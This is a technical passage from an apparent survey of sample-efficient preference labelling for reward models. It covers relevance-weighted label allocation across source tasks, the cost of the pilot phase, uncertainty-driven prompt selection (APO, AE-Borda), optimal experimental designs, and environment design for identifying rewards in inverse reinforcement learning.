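If the developer already knows the relevance weights, Chen and Wang divide a budget of $N$ source labels as follows:

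$$n_m = \left( \frac{|\nu_m|}{2\lVert\nu\rVert_1} + \frac{1}{2M} \right) N$$

The algorithm allocates half the labels according to the relevance weights and divides the other half equally among all source tasks. It then fits the rewards of all the source tasks together by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on large values and the constraint that the rewards lie in a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions. It estimates the target's reward as the sum of the fitted rewards, weighted by relevance, so it needs no labels on the target. It then draws a confidence region around this estimate and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable reward in the region. This guards against responses that score well only because the labels give little information about some of their features.

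With high probability, the policy's expected reward on the target is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible once

$$N = \tilde{O}\!\left( \frac{C^* \, \lVert\nu\rVert_1^2 \; k(d+M)}{\varepsilon^2} \right)$$

The symbol $\tilde{O}$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The factor $k(d+M)$ is the number of unknown parameters, with $dk$ for the shared representation and $k$ for each of the $M$ source tasks. Dividing by $\varepsilon^2$ means that halving the permitted shortfall quadruples the labels needed. The coverage coefficient $C^*$ is large when the labelled comparisons carry little information about some features of the target's best responses.

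The remaining factor, $\lVert\nu\rVert_1^2$, measures how much the weighted sum magnifies errors. It is 1 for weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but 25 for weights of 3 and −2, although both pairs add up to 1. A target well beyond the source tasks therefore needs many more labels than one between them, because estimating its reward means subtracting one large reward from another.

Under uniform sampling, $M\lVert\nu\rVert_2^2$ replaces $\lVert\nu\rVert_1^2$. It is never smaller, and the two are equal only when all the weights have the same size.

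### An example with 20 source tasks

Suppose there are 20 source tasks, two with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other 18 with weights of zero. Then $\lVert\nu\rVert_1^2 = 1$ and $M\lVert\nu\rVert_2^2 = 20 \times 0.52 = 10.4$, so the bound for uniform sampling requires 10.4 times as many source labels.

The rule itself delivers a smaller saving because half the labels go out in equal shares. The two relevant tasks receive 32.5% and 22.5% of the labels. Each of the others receives 2.5%, so the 18 irrelevant tasks together still take 45%. The variance term is

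$$V = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{0.36}{0.325} + \frac{0.16}{0.225}\right) = \frac{1.82}{N}$$

compared with $10.4/N$ under uniform sampling, which is a reduction by a factor of 5.7.

Dividing half the budget equally protects against wrong weights. If a bad estimate put all the relevance on two of the useless tasks, the two useful ones would still get 2.5% of the labels each, instead of none, and $V$ would be $20.8/N$. That is twice the figure for uniform sampling, and it is the worst case because every task gets at least half its uniform share.

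The saving shrinks quickly as the weights even out:

| Weights on the 20 source tasks | Saving according to the bounds | Saving with the actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 on two tasks, zero on the rest | 10.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.24 on one task, 0.04 on each of the rest | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.05 on every task | none | none |

Even the factor of 10.4 can overstate the advantage of dividing labels by relevance, because it uses the same weights for both methods. When the source tasks overlap, a developer who samples uniformly can reconstruct the target by giving small weights to all 20 tasks, and these weights may have a much smaller sum of squares. Suppose that $k = 8$, that the 20 reward vectors have equal length and spread evenly over the eight dimensions, and that the two relevant ones are at right angles. The best weights for uniform sampling then reduce its factor from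 10.4 to about 4.2. The full 10.4 applies when only the two relevant tasks provide any information about their directions.

These savings come from comparing upper bounds, so they are not guaranteed. Wang and colleagues proved a lower bound for uniform sampling in the earlier setting of numerical prediction. There, for the hardest possible target, the absolute rule is guaranteed to beat uniform sampling once the number of source tasks exceeds roughly $k^2$. With $k = 8$, that threshold is about 64 tasks, so the guarantee would not cover this example. Chen and Wang give no such lower bound for preference labels.

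### Estimating the weights with a pilot

In practice, the developer must estimate the relevance weights, which requires some labels on the target. Chen and Wang's second algorithm does this in two phases. The first three steps are the pilot phase.

1. Start from a guess $\nu^0$ at the relevance weights, or equal weights if there is nothing to go on. Divide a first batch of source labels by the rule above, using the guess, and fit the source tasks' rewards.
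2. Collect some labels on the target and fit its reward directly, with no help from the source tasks.
3. Find the weights that best reproduce the target's fitted reward from the sources' fitted rewards.
4. Divide a second batch of source labels by the same rule, now using the estimated weights. Refit the source rewards on these new labels alone. The fitted rewards span an estimate of the shared subspace.
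5. Collect more labels on the target and fit its reward inside that subspace, which leaves only $k$ numbers to determine. Then choose a cautious policy as before.

Step 3 uses the Lasso, a regression method that favours solutions with many exact zeros:

$$\hat\nu = \arg\min_{\nu} \; \frac{1}{2} \Big\lVert \sum_{m=1}^{M} \nu_m \hat\theta_m - \hat\theta_{\text{target}} \Big\rVert_{\Lambda}^2 + \beta \lVert\nu\rVert_1$$

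The first term is the mismatch between the weighted sum and the target's own estimate. The matrix $\Lambda$, an estimate of the Fisher information, makes a mismatch count more in directions where comparisons are informative. The second term penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which largely determines how many labels the second phase needs. The algorithm also restricts the search to weights near the initial guess.

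The estimated weights only determine how the budget is divided. Step 5 fits the target's reward from scratch instead of adding up the source rewards, so moderate errors in the weights waste labels but don't bias the result.

The second phase needs the same number of source labels as before, up to constants, and about $C^* k/\varepsilon^2$ target labels. Labelling the target alone would take about $C^* d/\varepsilon^2$. For a reward head with 4,096 features and a shared subspace of eight dimensions, step 5 therefore needs 512 times fewer target labels than the direct approach. But with 20 source tasks and $\lVert\nu\rVert_1 = 1$, the bound gives $8 \times 4{,}116 = 32{,}928$ source labels for every 4,096 target labels that the direct approach would use, a ratio of about eight to one. That could be worthwhile for the developer with the busy lawyers, or for one whose source labels will serve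 several targets. If target labels cost the same as any others, it would be cheaper to label the target.

### What the pilot costs

Chen and Wang treat the pilot as minor because its size does not depend on $\varepsilon$. As the developer demands a smaller shortfall, the second phase grows while the pilot stays the same size. At a realistic budget, though, the pilot may use more labels than the second phase.

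The target labels are the first difficulty. Step 2 fits the target's reward without the shared subspace, so the number of labels it needs grows with $d$ and not with $k$. Their condition is roughly

$$n_{\text{pilot}} \gtrsim C_\theta^2 \, \frac{M}{\lVert\nu\rVert_1^2}\, d$$

where $C_\theta$ is large if the source tasks barely cover some part of the shared subspace. If $C_\theta$ and the hidden constants are all 1, the 20-task example needs 81,920 pilot labels on the target. Labelling the target directly would take fewer than that unless $C^*/\varepsilon^2$ were above 20. The saving in target labels is therefore real only when the developer wants high accuracy, and a project that turned to source tasks because it could get just a few hundred target labels could not run this pilot as the theory prescribes.

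The source part of the pilot grows with $Mk(d+M)$, multiplied by the larger of two numbers. One depends on the initial guess through $R$, which must be at least $\sum_m \nu_m^2/|\nu^0_m|$. In the 20-task example, that sum is 10.4 for equal weights and 1 for a perfect guess. Splitting the guess equally between the two relevant tasks gives 1.04, so knowing which tasks matter reduces the sum nearly as much as knowing their weights. But guessing zero for a relevant task makes the sum infinite.

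The other number is the largest possible squared feature difference divided by the information in the worst-measured direction, and no guess can reduce it. The total information in a comparison is at most a quarter of its squared feature difference, and the worst-measured of the $d$ directions gets at most $1/d$ of that total. If all the source tasks provide the same information, the ratio is therefore at least $4d$, or 16,384 for 4,096 features. Read literally, the condition then requires more than ten billion source labels. The corresponding formula in Wang and colleagues includes its numerical constant and gives over four trillion samples for the same $M$, $k$ and $d$.

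The proofs hold under these conditions, though a far smaller pilot may well be enough. Chen, Du and Jamieson rescaled some of their formula's parameters before running their experiments. But a developer can't get a usable pilot size from the theory.

A pilot can cancel the saving. Suppose 8,000 source labels are enough to get the weights exactly right in the 20-task example. The table shows how many times smaller $V$ is than it would be if the developer skipped the pilot and divided the whole source budget evenly among the tasks.

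| Total source labels | Pilot labels discarded | Pilot labels reused |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 16,000 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 40,000 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

The algorithm as written discards the pilot labels when it refits the source rewards. With a budget of 9,000 labels, this leaves only 1,000 for the second phase, and uniform sampling would have worked better. Reusing the pilot labels removes most of this disadvantage. Chen, Du and Jamieson reused earlier samples in their experiments, although their theory assumes fresh samples in every round.

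This is also the most favourable row of the earlier table. If one task has a weight of 0.24 and the others 0.04, the saving is only 1.6 times, and a pilot whose labels are discarded is worthwhile only if it uses less than 39% of the budget. If all the weights are equal, there is no saving, and the developer learns this only after paying for the pilot. The theory does not cover how to run a pilot or audit its result.

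### When the assumptions fail

The method fails most seriously when the target depends on something none of the source tasks measure. Suppose the lawyers who review tenancy agreements care whether an answer cites the right statute, but the raters of letters and contracts don't. Every source reward then gives citations zero weight, and so does every reward in the subspace they span. Step 5 restricts the target's reward to that subspace. If two answers differ only in their citations and their true rewards differ by 1, the lawyers would prefer the better-cited answer 73% of the time, but the fitted model would predict 50%. Collecting more labels on the source tasks or the target would not correct this.

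The pilot can reveal a gap in the source tasks, because step 2 fits the target's reward without restricting it to the subspace. If that direct fit predicts new target labels clearly better than any weighted sum of the source rewards does, the source tasks are missing something. With few target labels, however, noise in the direct fit could hide a real gap. In Chen, Du and Jamieson's image experiments, their method did worse than uniform sampling on 24 of the 160 targets with the linear representation. They conjecture that tasks without gains fit the shared-representation assumption less well than the others, which would be this kind of failure.

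The assumption about information can fail mildly or badly. It fails mildly when labels on some tasks are uniformly less informative, for example because their comparisons are more lopsided. If $I_m$ is the information per label on task $m$, the best allocation is proportional to $|\nu_m|/\sqrt{I_m}$ instead of $|\nu_m|$. Suppose there are only the two tasks, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and labels on the second are a quarter as informative as labels on the first. The second task should then get 57% of the labels, but dividing by relevance alone would give it 40%. This mistake raises the variance by only 12%, which is tolerable.

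The assumption fails badly when some tasks provide no information about certain directions. For example, two Python functions can differ in features that don't vary between two condolence letters, and vice versa. No positive $C_1$ then satisfies the assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds. This is likely whenever the tasks are domains with different prompts. The assumption is much more plausible when raters apply different criteria to the same pool of prompts and responses, because the feature differences are then identical across tasks. Chen and Wang's motivating case is similar, with different users labeling data by different criteria. Their rule therefore looks better suited to dividing labels among users or criteria than among domains such as code and poetry.

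### Tests on language models

Chen and Wang report no experiments and leave testing with large language models to future work. No published study appears to have run that test by December 2026. The closest evidence comes from two methods that use some parts of the rule but do not estimate relevance to a target.

One is OGC-DPO, whose random first round serves as a pilot and uses 300 of the 1,800 labels. To test how much this round helps later choices, Vu and colleagues ran a variant on Llama-3.2-3B that kept the round but did not train the auxiliary models on its labels. The full method had a higher average reward in every round on all three datasets. On the dataset with two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, the advantage was largest in the second round and then narrowed as the variant's auxiliary models caught up. The result shows that information from a first round improves later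 choices, but not that the round was worth 300 labels, because both versions collected them. Both versions also trained the language model on those labels, so neither wasted them as Chen and Wang's algorithm does.

The other method concerns labels that already exist. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, train one language model on several preference datasets with direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. They first train a specialist on each dataset. While training the general model, they draw more examples from the datasets on which its loss exceeds the specialist's by the most. The share of dataset $m$ is

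$$\alpha_m = (1-c)\,q_m + \frac{c}{M}$$

where $q_m$ rises with the excess loss. Chen and Wang's rule has the same form, with $c = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and relevance in place of excess loss. A second version draws equally from all datasets and changes how much each one counts in the loss. The table gives average benchmark scores, in per cent, for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Datasets | All pooled | Equal sampling | Adaptive sampling | Adaptive loss weights |
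|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and coding | 35.14 | 35.47 | 40.19 | 41.75 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 49.37 | 53.21 | 53.81 | 53.50 |
| All three | 50.95 | 44.96 | 53.18 | 54.38 |

Adaptive sampling beat both simple baselines each time, though by only 0.6 points over equal sampling on the second mix. Equal sampling beat pooling by almost 4 points on helpfulness and harmlessness but lost to it by 6 points when coding was added.

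These results give only indirect support for uneven labelling. Corrado and colleagues aim to help whichever task is furthest behind, not a single target, and they choose how often to use existing labels, not which new ones to collect. The version that sampled equally and adjusted the loss scored higher on two of the three mixes, so uneven sampling was not essential to the gain. Both adaptive versions also stop learning from an example once the general model's loss on it is as low as the specialist's. The baselines don't do this, so it may explain part of the lead, independently of the mix of datasets.

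## Picking the tasks where a shared reward model is most uncertain

Relevance weights suit a developer with one target and a modest number of source tasks. When every prompt in a pool is a separate task, there may be thousands of tasks with at most one label each, which is far too few to estimate a relevance weight for any of them. But if all the prompts share one reward function, the developer doesn't need relevance weights, because every label improves the same reward weights $\theta$. The developer can calculate which prompt the reward model is most uncertain about and label that one next. Das and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Active Preference Optimization (APO).

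### How APO chooses a prompt

APO starts with a pool of prompts, candidate responses to each, and a fixed language model that supplies the features $\phi$. It then repeats four steps for each label.

1. Fit the reward weights to all the labels so far by maximum likelihood, keeping their length below a limit $S$.
2. Build the matrix $H = \lambda I + \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^\top$, which is the Fisher information of the labels so far plus a small term $\lambda I$ that makes it possible to invert the matrix from the start.
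3. For every pair of responses to every prompt, calculate the uncertainty $b = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, which is roughly the standard error of the predicted reward difference. Keep the most uncertain pair for each prompt.
4. Send the rater the prompt whose pair has the highest $b$, and add the verdict to the data.

When the budget runs out, APO averages all the weights it has fitted along the way and uses the average to score responses.

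The earlier example of accuracy and courtesy shows how this avoids labelling one task over and over. The responses differ only in accuracy on task A, only in courtesy on task B, and in both on task C. The table gives $b^2$ for each task, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and even odds throughout.

| Labels so far | A | B | C | Next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | C |
| C | 5.8 | 5.8 | 3.3 | A or B |
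| C, A | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | B |
| C, A, B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | C |

A and B are more uncertain than C after C gets its first label, so APO moves on to them instead of choosing C again.

For their experiments, Das and colleagues simplified the algorithm in two ways. They dropped the factor $p(1-p)$ from the matrix to save computation, so the raters' verdicts no longer affect which comparisons come next. They also collected labels in batches, taking the highest-scoring comparisons without updating the matrix after each pick. If the pool held many prompts like C, the first batch would contain only those prompts.

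### D-optimal and G-optimal designs

Statisticians know this problem as experimental design. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024), which applies the theory to human rankings, defines an optimal design as a distribution over the most informative choices that minimises some measure of uncertainty. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, explain the two measures that matter most here. A *D-optimal* design minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights, which means maximising the determinant of the information matrix. A *G-optimal* design minimises the largest variance of any prediction.

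The two criteria often agree. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that they have the same solution if all measurements are equally noisy and the budget can be divided in any proportions. For tasks A, B and C, the solution is to give each task a third of the labels. With $N$ labels and even odds, the variance is then $8/N$ on all three tasks.

Zhao and Jun classify APO as a G-optimal method because it always labels the comparison with the most uncertain prediction. It is also close to D-optimal. If we hold the earlier terms of the matrix fixed, a new label multiplies the determinant by $1 + p(1-p)b^2$. When all comparisons are equally close, the one with the highest $b$ increases the determinant most. Otherwise, a D-optimal rule, unlike APO, favours close comparisons, where labels are more informative.

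A developer can also plan all the comparisons before collecting any labels. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, argue that it is unrealistic to wait for each human rater's verdict before choosing the next comparison. Their method, ODPO, calculates what share of the budget each comparison should get, sends them all to raters together, and then fits the reward model once.

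All these designs are meant to produce an accurate reward model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that this goal differs from training a good language model.

### What the guarantee promises

Das and colleagues define the loss on a prompt as the reward of the best response minus the reward of the response that the trained system would pick. They prove that, with high probability, APO's worst-case loss after $T$ labels is at most about

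$$S^{3/2}\, d\, \sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{T}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Four times as many labels therefore halve the bound.

The proof bounds the loss on any prompt by the uncertainty $b$ of the relevant comparison multiplied by the overall error in the weights. APO always labels the most uncertain comparison, so no other comparison in the pool has a higher $b$. Each label shrinks the uncertainty in the direction it measures, so the sum of $b^2$ over the chosen comparisons grows only with the logarithm of $T$. The average $b^2$ therefore falls roughly as $1/T$, and $b$ roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

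The guarantee assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reward is linear in features the developer already has, and that both the features and the true weights have limited length. The factor $\kappa$ reflects how lopsided the comparisons could be. It is the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$ that weights of length $S$ allow, where $p$ is the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. It equals 4 if every comparison is even and about 21 if $p$ can reach 95%, and it grows exponentially with $S$. Das and colleagues also give a version for non-linear rewards, but its bound is looser by a factor of $\sqrt{\kappa}$ for Bradley–Terry comparisons.

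Scheid and colleagues prove that no way of choosing comparisons can guarantee a loss below a constant times $d/\sqrt{T}$ for every pool and reward, and that ODPO matches this bound up to constant and logarithmic factors. However, their results require at least $d^2$ labels, or about 16.8 million for a reward head with 4,096 features.

Control over the prompts also matters. If prompts arrive one at a time, an adversary chooses their order, and the developer can choose only which responses to compare, no algorithm can guarantee that the worst-case loss will approach zero.

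### How random prompts can miss what matters

Das and colleagues argue that developers need a method like APO because choosing prompts at random can fail however well the rest of the pipeline works. Their proof uses the pool described earlier, in which one prompt depends on a feature that the others don't. An example is a pool of 1,000 prompts with a budget of 50 labels.

The feature difference is again $(1, 0)$ on the 999 ordinary prompts and $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ on the odd prompt. The true weights are $\theta = \alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ with $\alpha = 2\ln 999 \approx 13.8$. On all 1,000 prompts, the better response has a reward $\alpha/2 \approx 6.9$ higher, and a rater picks it 99.9% of the time.

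All 50 random draws miss the odd prompt with probability $0.999^{50}$, or about 95%. If they do, all 50 verdicts favour the better response with the same probability. Both happen with probability $0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$, just above the simpler bound $1 - 2T/N = 0.9$.

With a length limit of 13.8, the maximum likelihood fit is then $\hat\theta = (13.8, 0)$. This fit gets every ordinary prompt right, but on the odd prompt it predicts a difference of $-6.9$ when the true difference is $+6.9$. Better pair selection could not have helped, since each prompt has only one possible pair.

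APO needs only two labels to identify the better response to every prompt in this pool. All the prompts are equally uncertain at the start, so suppose APO labels an ordinary one first. The odd prompt is then the most uncertain, because most of its feature difference lies along the feature not yet measured. APO therefore labels it next. If the rater picks the better response for both prompts, which has a 99.8% probability, the maximum likelihood fit with the same length limit is exactly the true $\theta$.

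The general guarantee is too loose to show this. With weights of length up to 13.8, $\kappa$ is about a million. At 50 labels the factor $\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ alone is 141, while the largest possible loss on any prompt is 6.9. The factor stays above 6.9 until about 21,000 labels, or 21 for every prompt in the pool.

### How much the odd prompt counts

How damaging this result is for random sampling depends on whether the goal is to reduce the worst-case loss or the average loss. The worst-case loss is large, at 6.9, but it occurs on only one prompt. The other 999 have zero loss, so the average over the pool is about 0.007.

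It also depends on a budget far smaller than the pool. With 1,000 random labels, the chance of missing the odd prompt falls to 37%, and with 3,000 it falls to 5%. Das and colleagues treat larger budgets as trivial because a developer could then label every prompt. That is reasonable for a pool of millions, but some labelling projects cover most of their prompts.

Random sampling is also unlikely to miss a common kind of prompt. If a tenth of the prompts were of the odd kind, 50 random draws would miss them all only 0.5% of the time. In general, if a share $q$ of the prompts are odd, $T$ random draws miss them all with probability $(1-q)^T$, and missing them adds $6.9q$ to the average loss. The expected increase in average loss from overlooking a single kind of prompt is the product of the two, which is largest when $q$ is about $1/T$. With 50 labels, it is never more than about 0.05.

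Several rare kinds of prompt can together cause errors that a developer would notice. Suppose the pool has 20 unusual prompts, each depending on its own feature. Fifty random draws would include about one of them, and the fitted model would be wrong on the other 19, for an average loss of 0.13. APO would label all 20 within its first 21 choices. If there were 200 such prompts, though, no method could cover them with 50 labels. The case for choosing by uncertainty is strongest when the pool contains more rare features than random draws will include but fewer than the budget can cover.

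In the original pool, the D-optimal and G-optimal designs both cover the single odd prompt by giving it 25 of the 50 labels, which doubles the variance on the other 999 prompts compared with labelling only those. The extra variance does no harm here because every contest is lopsided, but it could change many answers if the contests were close. The rule also doesn't distinguish important rare requests from corrupted text, since both have unusual features.

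Another objection, from Zhao and Jun, is that APO keeps labelling comparisons after their winner is clear. In their example there are $d$ prompts, each depending on its own feature. The better response leads by 1 on every prompt except the last, where it leads by only $\varepsilon$. That last comparison needs many more labels than the others, but APO chooses comparisons only by the width of each estimate's margin of error, regardless of whether the margin includes zero, so it spreads the labels almost evenly. The last comparison even gets slightly fewer labels than the rest, because each label on it is more informative.

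Their alternative is to label the comparison whose margin of error must shrink most before the winner is clear. Leaving out constants and logarithms, APO needs $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to determine every winner, and the alternative needs $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 prompts and a lead of 0.1 on the last one, that is 10,000 labels for APO and 200 for the alternative. Das and colleagues' version of APO for non-linear rewards drops a prompt once only one response could still be the best, but the version they tested on language models does not.

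Other researchers have cited the failure of random sampling without these qualifications. Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, adapt APO's rule for choosing prompts to rewards computed by a neural network. They justify this by noting that random selection has a constant loss, but don't mention that the proof of that loss requires a small budget. Their own guarantee also concerns the worst prompt in the pool.

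### Uncertainty about the best response

APO can use a label to find out which of two poor responses is worse. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) instead looks for prompts where the quality of the best response is uncertain. An earlier paper, *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2023), used the same rule.

AE-Borda measures the quality of a response by its *Borda score*, the probability that it beats another response drawn at random. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the random opponent may be the response itself, their Borda scores are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each score. For each prompt, it subtracts the highest lower estimate from the highest upper estimate, and it picks the prompt with the largest difference.

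Suppose a prompt has one response whose score is estimated to be between 0.85 and 0.90, and two others whose scores are each estimated to be between 0.1 and 0.5. AE-Borda would probably skip this prompt because the best response's range is only 0.05 wide. APO might well choose it, because it is unclear which of the two weaker responses is better. After choosing a prompt, AE-Borda pairs the response with the highest upper estimate with one drawn at random for comparison.

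Under the Bradley–Terry model, the guarantees of Das and colleagues and of Mehta and colleagues have the same goal. Das and colleagues present their measure of success as stricter because it requires the chosen response to match the *Condorcet winner*, which beats every alternative head to head. They say Mehta and colleagues only require it to match the response with the highest Borda score. But these are the same response under Bradley–Terry, because a higher reward gives a response both a higher Borda score and a head-to-head advantage. Both papers also define loss as the reward given up on the worst prompt, and for linear rewards both bounds on this loss fall as $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms.

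The two papers differ more in their assumptions. Mehta and colleagues allow non-linear rewards but require both the reward and the Borda score to be smooth functions of the same kind. Das and colleagues call this restrictive, since the Borda score is generally not linear even when the reward is. They also calculate that the earlier bound grows in proportion to $\kappa$, while theirs grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\kappa}$. In the 1,000-prompt example, $\kappa$ is a million and $\sqrt{\kappa}$ is a thousand.

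Comparing against a random response is another weakness, because raters will almost always prefer a sensible one and their verdict adds little information. For language models, Mehta and colleagues therefore draw both responses from trained models instead of from all possible text.

### Experiments with both methods

A small simulation by Mehta and colleagues is the cleanest test of prompt choice. They generated ten random reward functions in which one number described each prompt and another described each response. Each run started with 25 random comparisons and ended at 500. One baseline chose everything at random. Another chose prompts at random but used AE-Borda's rule for choosing responses, so it differed from AE-Borda only in how it chose prompts. AE-Borda had the lowest loss on both the median prompt and the worst one, so prompt choice helped by itself in this setting. However, these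 reward functions are far simpler than people's preferences about text.

The tests on language models are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small and old. Das and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier, rather than human raters, decided which of two continuations was better. From a pool of 5,000 comparisons, APO chose 5% and random sampling chose up to 40%. The reward model trained on APO's 5% was more accurate on 2,000 held-out comparisons than the one trained on the random 40%. They then trained one version of GPT-2 with a reward model that used 10% of the comparisons, chosen by APO, and another with the most accurate random-sampling reward model, which used 40%. The APO version won 60% of the match-ups between them. APO also had a higher win rate than a variant of Mehta and colleagues' method when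 each was compared with the model from before preference training.

Their other test used Gemma-2B and Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains conversations in which people judged responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model based on Mistral-7B stood in for the true reward. Das and colleagues used it to sort the comparisons by difficulty, then built a training pool of 8,000 with a larger share of hard ones. Comparisons in which the two responses scored closest made up 56% of the pool, compared with about 43% of the data it came from. APO again produced more accurate reward models than random sampling, and the final language model won 60% of its comparisons, with the same Mistral model as judge.

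Das and colleagues say that they built this pool to highlight the importance of careful selection, and that random sampling is more likely to do badly on it. We therefore can't tell from this result how large the advantage would be on an ordinary pool. It is also unclear why APO should do better on hard cases, because the version they ran ignores how closely matched the two responses are. In both tests the algorithm scored ready-made comparisons, each a prompt with its two responses, so the results don't separate the effect of choosing the prompt from that of choosing the response pair.

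Mehta and colleagues ran eight experiments with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on four datasets. Two of these, HH and a set of Reddit posts with ranked comments, already existed. The team created the other two, one with 28,000 requests for haiku and one with 217,000 questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. At each step the algorithm scored 96 random prompts and kept the top 32. GPT-4o-mini provided the preference labels, and GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's answers beat the answers the model gave before preference training. The baseline picked both prompts and responses at random.

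Active selection had the higher win rate, especially late in training. Mehta and colleagues report a largest improvement of over 13%, but describe the results as noisy because they could not repeat each run many times. On *Jeopardy!* the win rate hardly changed, which they expected, since learning the answer to one trivia question doesn't help with another. The labels for that dataset ranked a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The model trained with active selection more often declined to answer when it would have been wrong, though it seldom declined at all.

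Both guarantees cover the loss on the worst prompt, but these language-model tests measured only average accuracy and win rates. The counterexample gives almost no reason to expect a gain on those measures, so the average gains must come from something else, such as avoiding near-duplicate comparisons or, for AE-Borda, choosing better responses to compare.

These methods also depend on a good estimate of uncertainty. APO calculates it exactly from fixed features, but the language-model version of AE-Borda trains the whole network and has to approximate it with *dropout*, switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the output changes. Mehta and colleagues tested this on 20,560 *Jeopardy!* clues and found that the estimated uncertainty was highest for wrong answers, which suggests that it tracks the model's knowledge. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward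 Learning from Preferences* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. In its comparison, active selection did not beat random selection when the uncertainty came from dropout, but it did when the uncertainty came from an ensemble of networks or from a Laplace approximation, which estimates how far the weights could move without making the fit much worse.

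## Picking environments that reveal the person's reward

The methods described so far choose from a pool of existing prompts. A developer who trains robots or simulated agents can often build the tasks too, for example by moving the walls of a maze. Here a task is an *environment*, and the feedback is usually a demonstration, in which the person does the task, or a reward function that the person proposes and revises. Only a few methods for choosing environments use preference labels.

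Much of the reasoning about demonstrations also applies to comparisons. The environment limits which differences in behaviour can appear, and the best one to use next is the one that adds information about something still unknown. The number of tasks needed does not carry over, because we can learn the answers to many questions from one demonstration but to only one from a comparison.

### Why one environment fits many rewards

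*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent on a small grid with walls. Wherever it starts, the agent takes a shortest path to square $x$ and stays there. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps square $y$, which lies on a shortest path to $x$, is rewarding too, but less so. Both rewards produce the same behaviour in this layout, however long we watch, but moving the walls can distinguish them. In another layout, the agent heads for $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most four. This shows that $y$ is rewarding, and roughly how much compared with $x$.

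Some ambiguity about the person's reward remains in every environment, but it does no harm. Adding the same amount to the reward of every state never changes what the person does. Doubling all the rewards doesn't either, unless a known task reward sets their scale, as it does for Amin and colleagues.

The remaining ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to the kitchen in training but to a staircase in the building where the robot will work. The demonstrations can show how much the person values reaching the kitchen, but not how much they value reaching the staircase. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that, when training data depend only on the average reward of each action, two rewards can be indistinguishable in the training environment yet differ by any amount for actions whose effects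 have changed.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that behaviour in two suitably different environments is, in principle, enough to identify a person's reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the conditions to any number of demonstrators. The 2021 result assumes that people take better actions more often but don't always take the best one, and that the learner has the exact frequency of each action. These frequencies show how much better one action is than another, not just which is better. With only a few demonstrations, the learner doesn't have the exact frequencies, so the choice of environments matters more.

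### Seven tasks when the learner can choose anything

Amin and colleagues show how few tasks a learner needs if it can design them freely. They keep the same simple environment and change only the known task reward $R$. One state is a reference with a reward of 0. In every other state $s$, the person can either stay forever or move permanently to the reference state. The person stays in $s$ if $\theta_\star(s) + R(s)$ is above zero and leaves if it is below. The choice therefore shows whether $\theta_\star(s)$ is above or below $-R(s)$, and the next task sets $-R(s)$ to the middle of the remaining range.

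Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1, and one state has a true reward of 0.3. The search then goes as follows.

| Task | Task reward in this state | Person's choice | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Stay | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | Leave | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | Stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | Leave | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5 | −0.3125 | Leave | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 6 | −0.28125 | Stay | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |
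| 7 | −0.296875 | Stay | 0.296875 to 0.3125 |

The middle of the final range is 0.305. Each task halves the range, so after $t$ tasks the estimate is off by at most $2^{-t}$. The error is at most 0.016 after six tasks and below 0.01 after seven. The search needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ tasks to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. This number doesn't depend on how many states there are, because each task runs the search in all of them at once.

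This requires unusual control over the environment, because the learner must be able to set a separate task reward for every state and give every state a direct exit to the reference. The person must also show what they would do from every starting state. With 1,000 states besides the reference, seven demonstrations contain 7,000 yes-or-no answers, so a rater who compared staying with leaving one state at a time would need to make 7,000 comparisons. Every comparison would also have to be correct, since one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range. By the seventh task, the two options differ by only 0.003, and a Bradley–Terry rater would choose correctly just 50.1% of the time.

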